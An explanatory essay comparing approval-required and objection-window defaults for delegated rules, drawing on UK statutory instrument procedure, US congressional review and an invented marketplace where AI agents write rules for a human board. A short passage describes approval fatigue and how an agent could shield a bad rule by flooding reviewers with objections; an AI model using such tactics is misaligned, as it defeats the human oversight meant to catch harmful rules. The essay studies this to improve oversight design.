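# Approval-Required and Objection-Window Defaults for Delegated Rules

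## The difference between requiring approval and allowing objection

A delegated rule is a binding rule that one body writes using power given to it by another. UK ministers write regulations under Acts of Parliament, US federal agencies write them under federal statutes, and the European Commission adopts what EU law calls delegated acts. The delegate writes the rule, and the reviewer, which gave the delegate that power, can approve or stop it. Most reviewers are legislatures, but a company board or a panel of people supervising software can also be a reviewer.

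Legislatures delegate mainly because they cannot write everything themselves. UK Parliament's *Delegated legislation and other matters*, part of the House of Lords' procedural handbook, explains that Acts leave out many of the subsidiary and procedural details needed to carry out a policy, and so often give the Government power to fill them in. In the United States, Justice Byron White said Congress faced a "Hobson's choice" between the "hopeless task" of legislating for every special circumstance and handing its law-making function to the executive. He was dissenting in *INS v. Chadha*, the 1983 case in which the Supreme Court struck down the legislative veto, which let one or both Houses cancel an executive decision without passing a new law. White wanted Congress to be able to delegate and still stop individual decisions.

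The same shortage that led to the delegation also limits that middle course. Baroness Finn told the Lords that UK ministers and other bodies make about 3,500 statutory instruments (the usual legal form of delegated rules there) each year, and that Parliament considers around 1,000 of them (Parallel Parliament's *Statutory Instruments (Amendment) Bill [HL] Debate*). US agencies sent Congress 91,730 final rules between March 1996 and June 2025, according to official data cited in Pacific Legal Foundation's *The Congressional Review Act*. Over roughly the same three decades, presidents signed 42 resolutions overturning such rules, based on adding up the figures for each president in Brugger's *How Republicans supercharged a Clinton rule-busting law* (2026).

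Reviewers usually don't respond to a delegated rule, and their silence is hard to interpret. A reviewer may have read the rule and liked it, disliked it but lacked the votes, or never opened it. Someone therefore has to decide in advance what legal effect silence will have, and legislators normally do so in the law that grants the power. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Mechanisms for Agency Oversight After INS v. Chadha* (2026) puts the question as "what is the baseline if Congress fails to act?"

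### The two defaults

Under an approval-required default, a rule has no lasting effect unless the reviewer votes for it. Under an objection-window default, a rule takes or keeps effect unless the reviewer acts against it within a set time.

The main British and American procedures sort as follows:

- The UK affirmative procedure is approval-required: an instrument has "no effect, or no continuing effect, unless Parliament has expressly approved it", in the words of Erskine May's *Parliamentary control and scrutiny*, from the standard manual of parliamentary practice.
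- The UK negative procedure is an objection window: the instrument stands unless either House votes against it in time, usually within 40 days.
- A US report-and-wait provision is an objection window: an agency must notify Congress of an action and wait a set period, after which it may go ahead unless a new law forbids it.
- The US Congressional Review Act of 1996 is also an objection window: a rule stands unless both Houses pass a resolution of disapproval and the President signs it, or Congress overrides a veto, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Congressional Review Act (CRA)* (2026) sets out.
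- The proposed REINS Act is approval-required for "major" rules, broadly those with an annual economic effect of $100 million or more: under the US Senate's *Regulations from the Executive in Need of Scrutiny Act of 2025* (2025), such a rule could not take effect until Congress enacted a resolution approving it.

A single statute can contain both defaults. New rules of court procedure that the US Supreme Court sends to Congress can take effect on or after 1 December of that year if Congress does nothing. But a rule that creates, abolishes or modifies an evidentiary privilege (a right to keep certain communications out of evidence) has no force unless Congress approves it by statute, according to FindLaw's *Rules of procedure and evidence; submission to Congress; effective date*.

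Legislators tend to require approval mainly for instruments they consider important. In the UK, about 75% of instruments usually follow the negative procedure and about 25% the affirmative, according to the Institute for Government's *Secondary legislation*. A parliamentary committee suggested in 1973 that the choice should depend on whether a power substantially affects an Act, imposes taxation, or has some other special importance, such as creating serious crimes. Practice has never become uniform, according to Erskine May. Sorting instruments by importance is sensible, but it makes the effects of the two procedures harder to compare. If affirmative instruments fare differently from negative ones, the cause may be the procedure or the greater importance of the instruments.

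Silence here includes failed votes as well as inaction, because a motion that falls one vote short leaves a rule in the same position as no motion at all. The default therefore decides who has to assemble a majority, and the size of the majority required matters a good deal. In the UK, each House generally has a veto under either procedure, because both Houses must approve an affirmative instrument and either House can annul a negative one (financial instruments, which often go to the Commons alone, are an exception). In the United States, the two defaults differ much more. A President will usually veto the disapproval of a rule that the administration supports, so opponents are likely to need two-thirds of both Houses, whereas under an approval requirement either House can block the rule by withholding its vote. Moving a US rule from one default to the other therefore changes both the effect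 of silence and the size of the coalition needed to block the rule.

### Standstill, forced votes and amendment

Arguments about the two defaults are often about some other feature of the procedure. Three features in particular vary independently of whether silence blocks a rule or lets it take effect.

Approval requirements and objection windows can each come with or without a standstill, a period in which the delegate has notified a rule but may not yet put it into effect. Under the most common affirmative procedure, ministers lay a draft and cannot make it law until both Houses agree. But ministers can make some urgent instruments first and seek approval afterwards, usually within 28 or 40 days. England's coronavirus lockdown regulations took this route. Among objection procedures, where an Act calls for a draft but no approval, section 6 of the Statutory Instruments Act 1946 makes the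 minister wait 40 days (*Statutory Instruments of which drafts are to be laid before Parliament*, 2023). Most negative instruments are already law when they reach Parliament, and only a convention keeps them from coming into force for 21 days, as UK Parliament's *What happens to statutory instruments under the negative procedure* explains.

The EU uses an objection window with a standstill. Under Article 290 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (EUR-Lex, 2016), a law may provide that a delegated act enters into force only if neither the European Parliament nor the Council objects in time. *Article 97* of the EU's AI Act applies this condition, with a three-month window, to some of the rules the Commission can make under the Act.

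How much a missing standstill matters depends on whether acts done in the meantime remain valid. When UK emergency regulations lapse, anything already done under them remains valid. The Congressional Research Service notes that when Congress disapproves a rule already in force, the law treats the rule as though it "had never taken effect". Disapproval does not, however, return the money a firm has spent on complying. As an intermediate arrangement, a statute may let part of an action proceed during the wait, or let Congress end the wait early by voting its approval.

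A forced vote requires the reviewer to vote by a deadline, so that a rule cannot fail through neglect. Under the REINS bill, if either House has not voted on a major rule by the end of the review period of 70 session days, it must vote on the last day. The rule could then fail only if a House voted it down or the President refused to sign. This partly answers the usual complaint against approval requirements, that good rules fail while waiting for a vote. However, a House could still avoid the forced vote, because the bill preserves each House's right to change its own procedure at any time.

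Under the negative procedure, any MP may table a motion to annul an instrument, but the Government need not find time for it. Australia prevents such motions from being ignored. A senator or member has 15 sitting days after an instrument reaches Parliament to give notice of a motion to disallow it. If the motion has not been resolved or withdrawn 15 sitting days after that notice, the instrument ceases to have effect, according to the Parliament of Australia. One legislator's notice therefore turns an objection window into something close to an approval requirement, because the Government then needs a vote to keep the instrument in force.

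The power to amend is separate from the choice of default. Neither House at Westminster can normally amend a statutory instrument, and the REINS bill bars any amendment to a resolution of approval. Under either default, a reviewer who objects to one clause out of ten must accept or reject all ten. There are exceptions under both defaults. UK emergency regulations lapse after seven days without approval, but the two Houses can also agree to change them under section 27 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 (*Parliamentary scrutiny*). Australian legislators can strike out part of an instrument.

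| Procedure | If the reviewer does nothing | Can the rule apply during review? | Must the reviewer vote? | Can the reviewer change the text? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK draft affirmative | Rule fails | No | No | No |
| UK made affirmative | Rule lapses | Often | No | No |
| UK emergency regulations | Rule lapses | Yes | No | Yes |
| UK made negative | Rule stands | Yes, by convention after 21 days | No | No |
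| Australian disallowance | Rule stands | Yes | No, but an unresolved motion kills the rule | Can strike out parts |
| EU delegated act with objection clause | Rule takes effect | No | No | No |
| US Congressional Review Act | Rule stands | Yes, though major rules normally wait 60 days | No | No |
| REINS bill, major rules | Rule fails | No, except for 90 days in an emergency | Yes | No |

### An invented marketplace

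Nearly all the long-running records of these defaults come from legislatures, but the choice between them arises wherever one body writes rules faster than another can read them. The following case and its numbers are invented.

An online marketplace hosts software agents that buy and sell for their users. Its rules cover matters such as how long a selling agent must keep an offer open, when a buyer gets a refund, and what one agent may ask another about the person it represents. These rules come from an agent body, a group of AI agents with delegated power to write rules that bind other agents or their users. The body issues 200 rules a month. The human board that gave it this power and oversees it can read 40 rules a month carefully enough to judge them.

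That leaves 160 rules a month unread. They all take effect under an objection window, but under an approval requirement they fail unless the board approves them without examining them. The board reads a fifth of the rules it oversees, which is not drastically below the share of statutory instruments that Parliament considers, according to Baroness Finn's figures. However, considering an instrument can involve much less than reading it.

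### What counts as control

The board can stop any rule under either default, so that power is no basis for choosing between them. A better test is to compare what happens to the rules under each default with what the board would have decided had it read and understood each one. This test covers five outcomes: unwanted rules in force, wanted rules lost, delay, the board's time, and influence on what the delegate drafts.

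An unwanted rule in force is one that the reviewer would have rejected. It counts whether it took effect because no one objected in time or because the reviewer approved it without scrutiny, and it counts for more the longer it stays in force. The Congressional Research Service expects actions that need approval to match Congress's preferences more often than actions that take effect unless Congress disapproves, largely because the president can veto a disapproval. That reason does not apply to a marketplace board whose decisions no one can veto.

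The opposite error is losing a rule that the approver would have approved. Congress may favour a proposal in principle but never reach it because other business comes first. In the marketplace, a sound refund rule might never be reviewed because it was 41st in the pile.

Both approval requirements and objection windows can add time between the delegate finishing a rule and the rule taking effect. The Congressional Research Service warns about delay from approval requirements in time-sensitive matters, but an objection window can be slower than a prompt approval vote if it keeps the rule from taking effect for a long time.

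Review takes time, and the hours spent are a poor measure of care. The Hansard Society, a British research body on Parliament, found in *Living on a prayer (motion)* that the Commons spent a median of 70 minutes on debates about made negative instruments and 20 minutes on affirmative ones. It suggests that this is because members may scrutinise instruments more closely when they want to debate them. That is plausible, but the figure for negative instruments covers only those that were debated.

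Influence on drafting is the hardest of the five to observe. Waiting periods give members of Congress time to shape a proposal informally, and a delegate that expects a refusal may never submit the rule. Counts of rejected rules don't capture either effect. According to the Institute for Government, the Commons last annulled a negative instrument in 1979 and last refused an affirmative one in 1978. The same record would result if ministers carefully anticipated objections or if the House had stopped scrutinising the instruments.

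## What theory predicts about silence, attention and control

The marketplace board reads 40 of the 200 rules it receives each month, so the default mostly determines what happens to the other 160. How much that matters depends on how many of those 160 are bad, meaning that the board would have rejected them. Suppose that 5% of all the rules are bad, and that the board picks its 40 at random, catches 80% of the bad rules it reads and never rejects a good one by mistake. These figures, like the marketplace, are invented.

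### Counting the errors

An average month brings 10 bad rules and 190 good ones. The board reads 40 rules, 2 of them bad. It catches 1.6 of the bad rules and misses 0.4. The 160 rules it doesn't read are the other 8 bad ones and 152 good ones.

An objection window therefore leaves 8.4 bad rules in force. Under an approval requirement, if every unread rule fails, 0.4 bad rules take effect, but the marketplace loses 152 good ones. If the approver instead approves all the unread rules to keep the marketplace running, 8.4 bad rules are again in force.

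| Default and behaviour | Bad rules in force | Good rules lost |
|---|---|---|
| Objection window | 8.4 | 0 |
| Approval required, unread rules fail (strict approval) | 0.4 | 152 |
| Approval required, board rubber-stamps unread rules | 8.4 | 0 |

An approval requirement keeps out more bad rules only if the board is prepared to let rules die unread. To see when it should, let q be the share of unread rules that are bad, H the harm a bad rule does and B the benefit a good one brings. Letting an unread rule take effect is worth (1 − q)B − qH on average, and blocking it is worth nothing. Blocking is better when

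qH > (1 − q)B.

At q = 5%, H must exceed 19 times B. The table shows the same ratio, since strict approval keeps out 8 more bad rules but also 152 more good ones, and 152 divided by 8 is 19. The threshold falls quickly as q rises. If only 1% of unread rules are bad, H must exceed 99 times B, but if 20% are bad, it must exceed only 4 times B.

The board does not know q, but it can estimate q from the rules it reads, provided it picks them at random. One month is too short. If each rule independently has a 5% chance of being bad, the board will find no bad rules in about one month out of five. Over a year, it would read 480 rules and find about 19 bad ones, which is enough for a rough estimate.

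H and B cover the whole time a rule is in force. If users notice a bad refund rule within a week and the board repeals it, H may be only a few times B. A rule that lets selling agents collect buyers' medical histories does harm that repeal cannot undo. The ratio of H to B could easily be below 19 for refund rules and above 19 for privacy rules, so a board that can sort rules by subject before reading them has no reason to use one default for both.

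When the reviewer eventually catches up, strict approval only delays good rules. Here the unread backlog grows by 160 a month and reaches 1,920 after a year, so the board will never get to most of it, and the good rules left unread will never take effect.

### Tired readers and rubber stamps

The example assumes that the board reads every rule with equal care, however many it has to read. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), a paper on human approval of actions by AI coding agents, instead treats attention as limited. It compares a safeguard that sends a reviewer five actions a day with one that sends five hundred. In the second case, the reviewer is tired and primed to keep approving by the three-hundredth routine approval, so a malicious action late in the queue gets through. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes the same "approval fatigue" among people who supervise AI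 agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls it "oversight saturation" when agents produce more than people can review, and warns that this can happen long before any failure is visible. Reviewers may also come to trust automated output too much and, over time, lose the skills they need to check it.

Suppose the board deals with its backlog by giving all 200 rules a fifth of the time each. If its detection rate falls in proportion, from 80% to 16%, it catches 1.6 of the 10 bad rules, the same number as before. Skimming catches more if a quick look finds more than a fifth of what a careful reading would, and fewer if fatigue pushes the rate below 16%. Either way, every rule that passes now carries the board's approval, which outsiders may take as a sign that someone checked it.

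A reviewer may have good reason to rubber-stamp proposals even when it isn't tired. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In their model, a principal and an agent each put effort into learning the payoffs of possible projects. With probability E, the principal learns enough to choose her favourite. Otherwise she depends on the agent, who learns the payoffs with probability e and proposes his own favourite, which is worth to her, on average, a fraction α of hers. Before subtracting the cost of her effort, her expected payoff is therefore E + (1 − E)eα times the payoff from her favourite project. Since α is above zero, an uninformed principal does better to accept the agent's proposal than to refuse it or choose blindly. An overloaded principal has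 a low E, so the agent makes most of the decisions even though she keeps the right to decide.

In the marketplace, a positive α corresponds to the average unread rule doing more good than harm, which holds when H is below 19 times B. A board that knew the ratio of H to B would rubber-stamp rules when it was below 19 and block them when it was above. The approval requirement would therefore give the same result as an objection window below 19 and add protection only above it. But real reviewers don't know the ratio and may face pressure from people waiting for the rules. They might rubber-stamp privacy rules as readily as refund rules, in which case the approval requirement would give no protection.

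Aghion and Tirole also find a benefit in light supervision. An agent who expects the principal to overrule him has less reason to investigate projects, so a principal who supervises less gets more initiative from him. The agent's rewards in the model include perks, skills and a chance to signal ability. It is unclear whether an AI agent body would respond the same way, though its training or instructions might reward it for getting rules adopted.

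### Why nobody may object

Users of the marketplace could object to a harmful refund rule during an objection window, so the board wouldn't have to rely on its own reading to find it. A single specific complaint might save the board hours of searching. But each user would prefer that someone else check the rules and complain.

*Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) introduced a game with this structure, and *Yes, I'll do it* (Kopányi-Peuker, 2018) sets out the standard version. Each of n people gains b if at least one person acts, and anyone who acts loses c, which is smaller than b. If nobody acts, everyone gets nothing. For a marketplace rule, acting means reading the rule and filing an objection, and b is what each user gains if the board stops the rule.

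A person who objects gets b − c for certain. A person who stays silent gets b if at least one of the others objects. In the symmetric mixed equilibrium, everyone objects with the same probability p, and p is such that objecting and staying silent pay equally well:

b − c = b[1 − (1 − p)^(n−1)].

Rearranging gives (1 − p)^(n−1) = c/b, which is the chance that all the others stay silent. The chance that everyone stays silent is (1 − p)^n, or

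(c/b)^(n/(n−1)).

If objecting costs a tenth of what each person would gain, so that c/b = 0.1, the results are:

| Possible objectors | Chance that each one objects | Chance that nobody objects |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 1% |
| 5 | 44% | 5.6% |
| 10 | 23% | 7.7% |

Adding possible objectors makes total silence more likely. For each person, the chance that everyone else stays silent is always c/b, here 10%, because that is the chance at which the person is indifferent between objecting and staying silent. As the group grows, the chance that this person also stays silent rises towards certainty, so the risk of total silence rises towards 10%. Someone who was the only person affected would always object, because they would have nobody else to rely on.

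These results assume that everyone knows the size of the group, recognises the rule as harmful and has the same amount to gain and lose. They also assume that people decide at the same moment without talking to each other, and that one objection is enough to stop the rule. *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025) reports that laboratory experiments usually confirm that individuals volunteer less in larger groups, but not that larger groups fail more often. The model is more useful for explaining how people who all want to object can stay silent than for predicting how often they will.

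*Single-payer Volunteers' Dilemma* (Bergstrom, 2012) shows that larger groups still fail more often when several people can volunteer but only one of them is selected to do the work, so making objections easier to share out does not remove the problem. Kopányi-Peuker notes that the game also has n equilibria, one for each person, in which only that person volunteers and the rest rely on them. People who decide simultaneously have no way to settle on one of these equilibria, so it helps to have a rule that names in advance the official responsible for objecting.

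The outcome is worse if c is instead larger than b. Suppose a rule costs each of 10,000 users two dollars a month, and a proper objection takes three hours to write. No single user gains enough to justify the effort, even though the group loses $20,000 every month. The predicted chance of an objection is zero, whatever the size of the group. An objection window is most likely to let through harms that are spread thinly across many people, unless some organisation complains on their behalf.

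In most legislatures one objection is also not enough, because an objector still has to win a vote. Australia's disallowance procedure comes closest to the model.

### Fire alarms

McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) take a more hopeful view of silence in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*. They distinguish "police patrol" oversight, in which legislators search for misconduct by agencies, from "fire alarm" oversight, in which they wait for affected groups to complain. On this view, a Congress that rarely inspects agencies may still control them well.

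Legislators have reasons to prefer alarms. McCubbins, in *Abdication or Delegation?*, points out that waiting for complaints saves legislators time, ensures that the problems they take up matter to constituents, and lets them earn credit for fixing those problems. Legislators also don't need to master the technical details of a policy, only to learn enough to infer whether the agency is serving their interests. US procedural law requires agencies to announce their plans, invite comments and answer the evidence they receive, so interested groups can follow what an agency is doing and call in Congress at any point.

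In the marketplace example, if complaints brought all 10 bad rules into the board's pile of 40, the board would catch 8, leaving 2 in force instead of 8.4. If complaints brought in only half, 6 would remain in force. Complaints also raise the break-even point for blocking unread rules. When 8 of the 10 bad rules are in the pile, only 2 remain among the 160 unread ones, so q falls to 1.25% and blocking the unread rules is worthwhile only if H exceeds 79 times B. A board with reliable complainants therefore has a much stronger case for an objection window than a board without them.

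But complainants have their own interests. Cameron and Gordon (2021), in *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability*, review several ways these interests distort what an overseer hears. They draw on work by Canice Prendergast to note that clients complain when a bureaucrat wrongly refuses them a benefit but not when they wrongly receive one. In courts, a dissenting judge with views that are too extreme may raise the alarm so often that the higher court stops listening. Complaints from a group that always wants the same outcome give little information unless others can easily check its evidence. The group's silence can be more informative. Civil engineers always call for more spending on infrastructure, so a year in which they didn't would suggest that the roads were in good shape.

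### When the complainants are software

Many of those affected by the marketplace's rules are software agents acting for users. They differ from the constituents McCubbins and Schwartz had in mind, most obviously because they can read all 200 rules every month for very little money, so harms spread thinly over many users could finally attract complaints. If c/b falls from 0.1 to 0.001, the equilibrium chance that ten possible objectors all stay silent drops from 7.7% to about 0.05%.

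That figure assumes that every agent recognises the harm, but agents built on the same model may miss the same harms. Suppose each of ten agents overlooks 30% of harmful rules. If their errors are independent, all ten will overlook about six harmful rules in a million, but if they are copies that overlook the same rules, they will together miss 30%, no better than one agent alone. The risk is greater still if the agent body that wrote the rules also runs on that model.

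Whether agents object also depends on their instructions. An agent told to get a good price will object to a rule that costs its user money, but it may have no reason to object to one that speeds up trades by exposing its user's private information. This is Prendergast's problem again, since the agents would accept a rule that was wrongly generous to them. People whom the rules affect but who have no agent in the marketplace would raise no objection.

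Complaints that are easy to file can also overwhelm the board. McCubbins argues that because taking part in agency proceedings is expensive, it indicates how seriously a group takes the outcome. Software removes most of that expense, so a complaint indicates much less. Suppose agents flag 90% of bad rules but also 10% of good ones. The board then reads all 28 flagged rules and spends its remaining time on 12 others, leaving about 2.7 bad rules in force. If the agents flag 30% of good rules, the board can read only 40 of the 66 flagged rules and leaves about 5.6 bad ones in force. If they flag everything, the number of bad rules left in force returns to 8.4. An agent could therefore protect one bad rule by objecting to all the others. *Oversight Has a Capacity* notes that flooding a human reviewer is already a recognised form of attack.

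The best response to this problem is to require evidence. Cameron and Gordon find that alarms from an incumbent's electoral rivals can be very informative, but only if voters can verify them with almost no effort. Software agents could often meet that standard. For example, an agent could attach the record of a trade in which a refund rule produced the wrong result, and the board could replay it in minutes. The board could also limit each agent to a few objections a month, which would restore some of the burden that made complaints informative. Neither measure helps with harms that leave no record or that every agent overlooks.

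### Reading a record without rejections

If the board goes a year without rejecting a rule, the agent body may be anticipating objections, nobody may be checking, or the two may want the same things. The same explanations could apply to the UK House of Commons' decades without annulling an instrument. The board has a great deal of control in the first case and almost none in the second, so the rejection rate alone doesn't show how much control it has.

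The agent body has more reason to compromise under strict approval than under an objection window. Suppose it prefers a version of a rule that the board would reject, but could draft a compromise that the board would accept. Under an objection window with random reading, the preferred version takes effect 84% of the time, because 80% of the time nobody reads it and 4% of the time the board reads it but misses the problem. The compromise always takes effect. If the agent body loses nothing from a rejection except the rule itself, it will compromise only when it values the compromise at more than 84% of the preferred version. Under strict approval, the preferred version takes effect 4% of the time and the compromise 20%, so the agent body will compromise when it values the compromise at more than a fifth of the preferred version.

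Strict approval therefore affects drafting much more than one would expect from the number of rules rejected. Rubber-stamping removes that effect, because the odds return to 84%. An objection window with good alarms can have the same effect as strict approval. If complaints brought every bad rule to the board and the board had time to read them, the preferred version would survive only 20% of the time and the compromise would always survive. The agent body would then face the same one-fifth threshold as under strict approval, and the marketplace would not lose 152 good rules a month.

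Political scientists have disagreed for decades about which explanation fits Congress. *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) describes two camps. One equates delegation with abdication because it assumes that expert bureaucrats will mislead legislators, while the other points to legislators' extensive use of oversight. In *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy* (1982), Weingast and Moran argued that rare hearings and superficial reviews could not settle the question, because legislators seldom have to carry out an effective threat. They looked instead at whether an agency's work changed when its overseers' preferences did.

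Weingast and Moran studied the Federal Trade Commission, which many people regarded as out of control by 1979. They measured the views of the Senate subcommittee that oversaw it using voting scores from Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal advocacy group. Between 1964 and 1976, when the subcommittee's scores were higher, a larger share of the commission's cases fell under the Truth-in-Lending Act, a newer consumer law, and a smaller share fell under older statutes. The subcommittee's membership then changed almost completely, and its average score fell from 57 to 26 between 1977 and 1979. They argued that Congress clashed with the commission in 1979 because the new subcommittee was reversing its predecessor's policies, which the commission had been following faithfully.

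This is better evidence than a count of hearings, but it concerns only one agency, and a change in public opinion could have moved senators and commissioners in the same direction without either controlling the other. Weingast and Moran also warn that the subcommittee may not have represented Congress as a whole. An agency can be very responsive to a few legislators while the rest have little influence over it.

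Records of drafting and negotiation can show congressional influence that a count of vetoes would miss. Bruff and Gellhorn (1977), in *Congressional Control of Administrative Regulation*, studied five federal programmes whose rules Congress could veto without the President's agreement. In all five, agencies and congressional committees negotiated over the content of rules. In one case, the Federal Energy Administration wrote a rule to appease small oil refiners, who had influence in Congress, in the hope of avoiding an unfavourable review. The concession served a particular industry, so a delegate that anticipates review does not always give the reviewer as a whole what it wants.

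A tally can also miss outright defeats. In 1976 the Federal Election Commission's campaign-finance rules had to lie before Congress for 30 legislative days. Congress turned down the Commission's request to stay for two more days and adjourned after 28. The rules failed to take effect before that year's elections, and no member had to vote against them. Because the objection window counted legislative days, Congress could block the rules by doing nothing.

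Acs (2019), in *Congress and Administrative Policymaking*, builds two models and tests them statistically on federal regulations where their predictions differ. In one, Congress can veto agency actions. In the other, it has influence only in coalition with the president. The results consistently favour the veto model, even for actions the president endorsed. Congress seems to have more influence over rules than its few formal disapprovals imply, at least on average.

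For more direct tests, the marketplace board could slip known bad rules into its own reading pile to measure how many it catches, and audit a random sample of rules already in force to learn how many it would have rejected. A high share of bad rules in that audit would rule out both effective deterrence and shared aims, while a low share would leave both possible. To tell them apart, the board could announce that it will review refund rules this month but not shipping rules, swap the two the next month, and audit both groups afterwards. If bad rules are more common in whichever group was not under review, the threat of review is having an effect.

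Such a test could take more than two years. Suppose 5% of rules are bad with review and 10% without it, and the board audits 20 rules from each group every month with its usual 80% detection rate. By common statistical standards, it would need about 550 rules in each group to detect the difference reliably. The board would also have to keep the agent body from learning about the later audits, because a delegate that expected them to have consequences would draft carefully all the time.

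## Approval and annulment of statutory instruments in the UK

The UK Parliament applies both defaults to hundreds of instruments every session, so its records allow a comparison within a single institution. The comparison is imperfect because the ministers who write the instruments also usually have a majority in the House of Commons and control most of its timetable.

### How an instrument passes under each procedure

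Under the draft affirmative procedure, a minister lays an unsigned draft before both Houses, or before the Commons alone if it concerns taxation. The Joint Committee on Statutory Instruments checks the drafting and whether the minister has the power to make the instrument. The Lords Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee examines the policy. The Commons has no equivalent committee, according to the Institute for Government.

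In the Commons, the draft then usually goes to a Delegated Legislation Committee of 16 to 18 MPs, whom the party whips in effect choose separately for each instrument (England, 2024, *Statutory Instruments Dashboard 2023-24*). The committee can normally debate the instrument for up to 90 minutes, but it votes only on whether it "has considered" it. Even if members vote against that motion, the instrument moves on to its next stage because the vote does not decide its merits (UK Parliament, *Draft affirmative Motion to consider the instrument tabled*). The whole House votes on approval on a later day, normally without debate.

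The Lords debate the draft in their chamber or in Grand Committee, a sitting in another room that any peer can attend, but they vote on approval in the chamber. Neither House has a general deadline for its vote, so the instrument remains a draft if nobody brings it forward.

The Armed Forces Commissioner regulations of 2026 followed the usual route. The Government laid the draft on 15 January and tabled the committee's motion to consider it on 4 February. The Commons approved it on 18 March, the first of four instruments that MPs approved in a row that day without debate (transcript in Parallel Parliament, *Business without Debate*, 2026).

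Under the made affirmative procedure, the minister signs the instrument first and Parliament votes on it later, usually within 28 or 40 days. Days when Parliament is dissolved, between sessions, or adjourned for more than four days don't count towards the limit. An instrument with a 28-day limit signed just before a six-week recess could stay in force for ten weeks without a vote.

Under the made negative procedure, the minister also signs the instrument first. Ministers usually follow the convention that it should not take effect for 21 days, though 17 instruments broke this convention in the 2023–24 session, about 6% of those it covered. During the 40-day window, which pauses for similar breaks, either House can pass a motion, known as a prayer, asking the monarch to annul the instrument. If the motion passes, the Government must revoke the instrument. After the 40 days, members can still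 propose revocation, but the legal effect of a successful motion is untested, according to the Hansard Society's *Living on a prayer (motion)*.

### How often Parliament rejects an instrument

Ministers laid 459 instruments between November 2023 and early May 2024. England counts 136 draft affirmative and 7 made affirmative instruments among them. The dashboard gives both 270 and 291 as the number of made negative instruments, but only 291 brings the sum of the categories close to 459. Using that figure, about 63% of instruments followed the made negative procedure and 31% followed one of the two affirmative procedures. The affirmative share is usually a quarter.

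Parliament almost never rejects an instrument under either procedure. *The Legislative Process*, a 2018 report by the Lords Constitution Committee, cites a 2014 Hansard Society count of 16 rejections among more than 169,000 instruments since 1950. The Commons made 11 of these rejections and the Lords made 5. In 2015 the Lords voted to postpone considering regulations cutting tax credits until ministers had obtained an independent analysis and drawn up a scheme to protect the people affected. The Government delayed the regulations and then abandoned them. Including this vote brings the total to 17, although strictly the Lords had only postponed a decision.

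The last negative instrument to fall in the Lords fell in 2000, and the last affirmative one in 2015. The Commons has not rejected an instrument of either kind since the 1970s. The Institute for Government lists no later defeat in either House.

Parliament rejected 17 of 169,000 instruments, or 0.01%, but many of the 169,000 never needed to come before it. The Constitution Committee reports that in the years up to 2015, only about 1,200 of the 3,000 to 3,500 instruments made annually were subject to parliamentary scrutiny. If the same proportion held throughout the period, Parliament rejected about 0.03% of the instruments it could have rejected.

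Some of the few recorded rejections were ones the Government wanted. Hansard (2002), the official record of Parliament, lists 17 Commons rejections since 1945, though officials warned that the list might be incomplete. In six of these, the House was agreeing to the Government's own motion. Two others concerned immigration rules, which are not statutory instruments, and one concerned a railway scheme under a separate procedure. In another, the Speaker refused to put the question because the copy of the regulations was defective.

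One of the remaining seven, a 1956 order on solicitors' pay, was rejected because its supporters had no teller to count their votes. The House rejected the most recent, a 1979 order on paraffin prices, by accepting an opposition motion without a formal vote.

The record of rejected affirmative instruments is even shorter. According to evidence given to the High Court in 2024, the Commons rejected five between 1950 and 2014. Five entries on the Hansard list fit that description. Four are constituency boundary orders that the Government asked MPs to reject in 1969, and the fifth is the draft Dock Labour Scheme, which MPs voted down in July 1978. If these are the same five, the Commons rejected an affirmative instrument against the Government's wishes only once in that period.

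Because ministers may avoid proposing what Parliament would refuse, these numbers can't settle which procedure gives it more control.

### What the debate times measure

The Hansard Society measured every debate on delegated legislation in both Houses during the 2019–21 session. Debates on negative instruments were much longer, especially in the Commons:

| 2019–21 session | Commons | Lords |
|---|---|---|
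| Median debate on affirmative instruments | 20 minutes | 46 minutes |
| Median debate on made negative instruments | 70 minutes | 76 minutes |
| Shortest made negative debate | About 25 minutes | 41 minutes |
| Affirmative debates of 10 minutes or less | 37 | 7 |
| Made negative instruments debated | 8 | 16 |

The medians compare a handful of the most contentious negative instruments with affirmative instruments of every kind, so they are not good evidence that an objection window produces better scrutiny. The Commons debated only 8 of the 904 made negative instruments that ministers laid in that session. Those 8 had already attracted a motion against them and been given time for debate, whereas affirmative instruments get a debate whether or not anyone is interested.

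Eight debates of 70 minutes, divided among all 904 negative instruments, come to about 37 seconds per instrument. This figure is rough, since it treats the median as an average and some debates covered more than one instrument, but it is far below 20 minutes.

Neither figure shows what would happen if an instrument moved from one procedure to the other. A dull negative instrument might get ten minutes in committee if it needed approval, and a controversial one might get 70 minutes under either procedure.

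### The 2023 public order regulations

The Public Order Act 1986 lets the police impose conditions on a march or assembly that they reasonably believe may cause "serious disruption to the life of the community". Breaking those conditions can be a crime. In 2022 Parliament gave the Home Secretary power to amend the Act by regulations that define serious disruption, subject to the draft affirmative procedure. While the bill was before the Commons, the minister Victoria Atkins told MPs that the threshold would be "clarified, not changed", and noted that both Houses would have to debate and approve any definition.

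In January 2023 the Government proposed two amendments to another bill that would have counted a hindrance as serious disruption if it was "more than minor". The Lords rejected one on 7 February, and ministers dropped the other. On 27 April the Government laid draft regulations containing the same changes. The Home Office estimated that the police would impose 20% to 50% more conditions on protests, leading to 181 to 454 extra prosecutions a year, on top of about 900.

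The Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee reported in May that it knew of no earlier case in which a government had used regulations to bring back measures so soon after Parliament had rejected them in a bill. It also criticised the Home Office for consulting law enforcement bodies but not the public. The Commons nevertheless approved the regulations on 12 June by 277 votes to 217. The next day the Lords rejected a motion to refuse approval, by 154 votes to 68. They then approved the regulations in a resolution expressing regret at how the Government had brought them forward and calling on ministers to withdraw them. A minister signed the regulations a day later.

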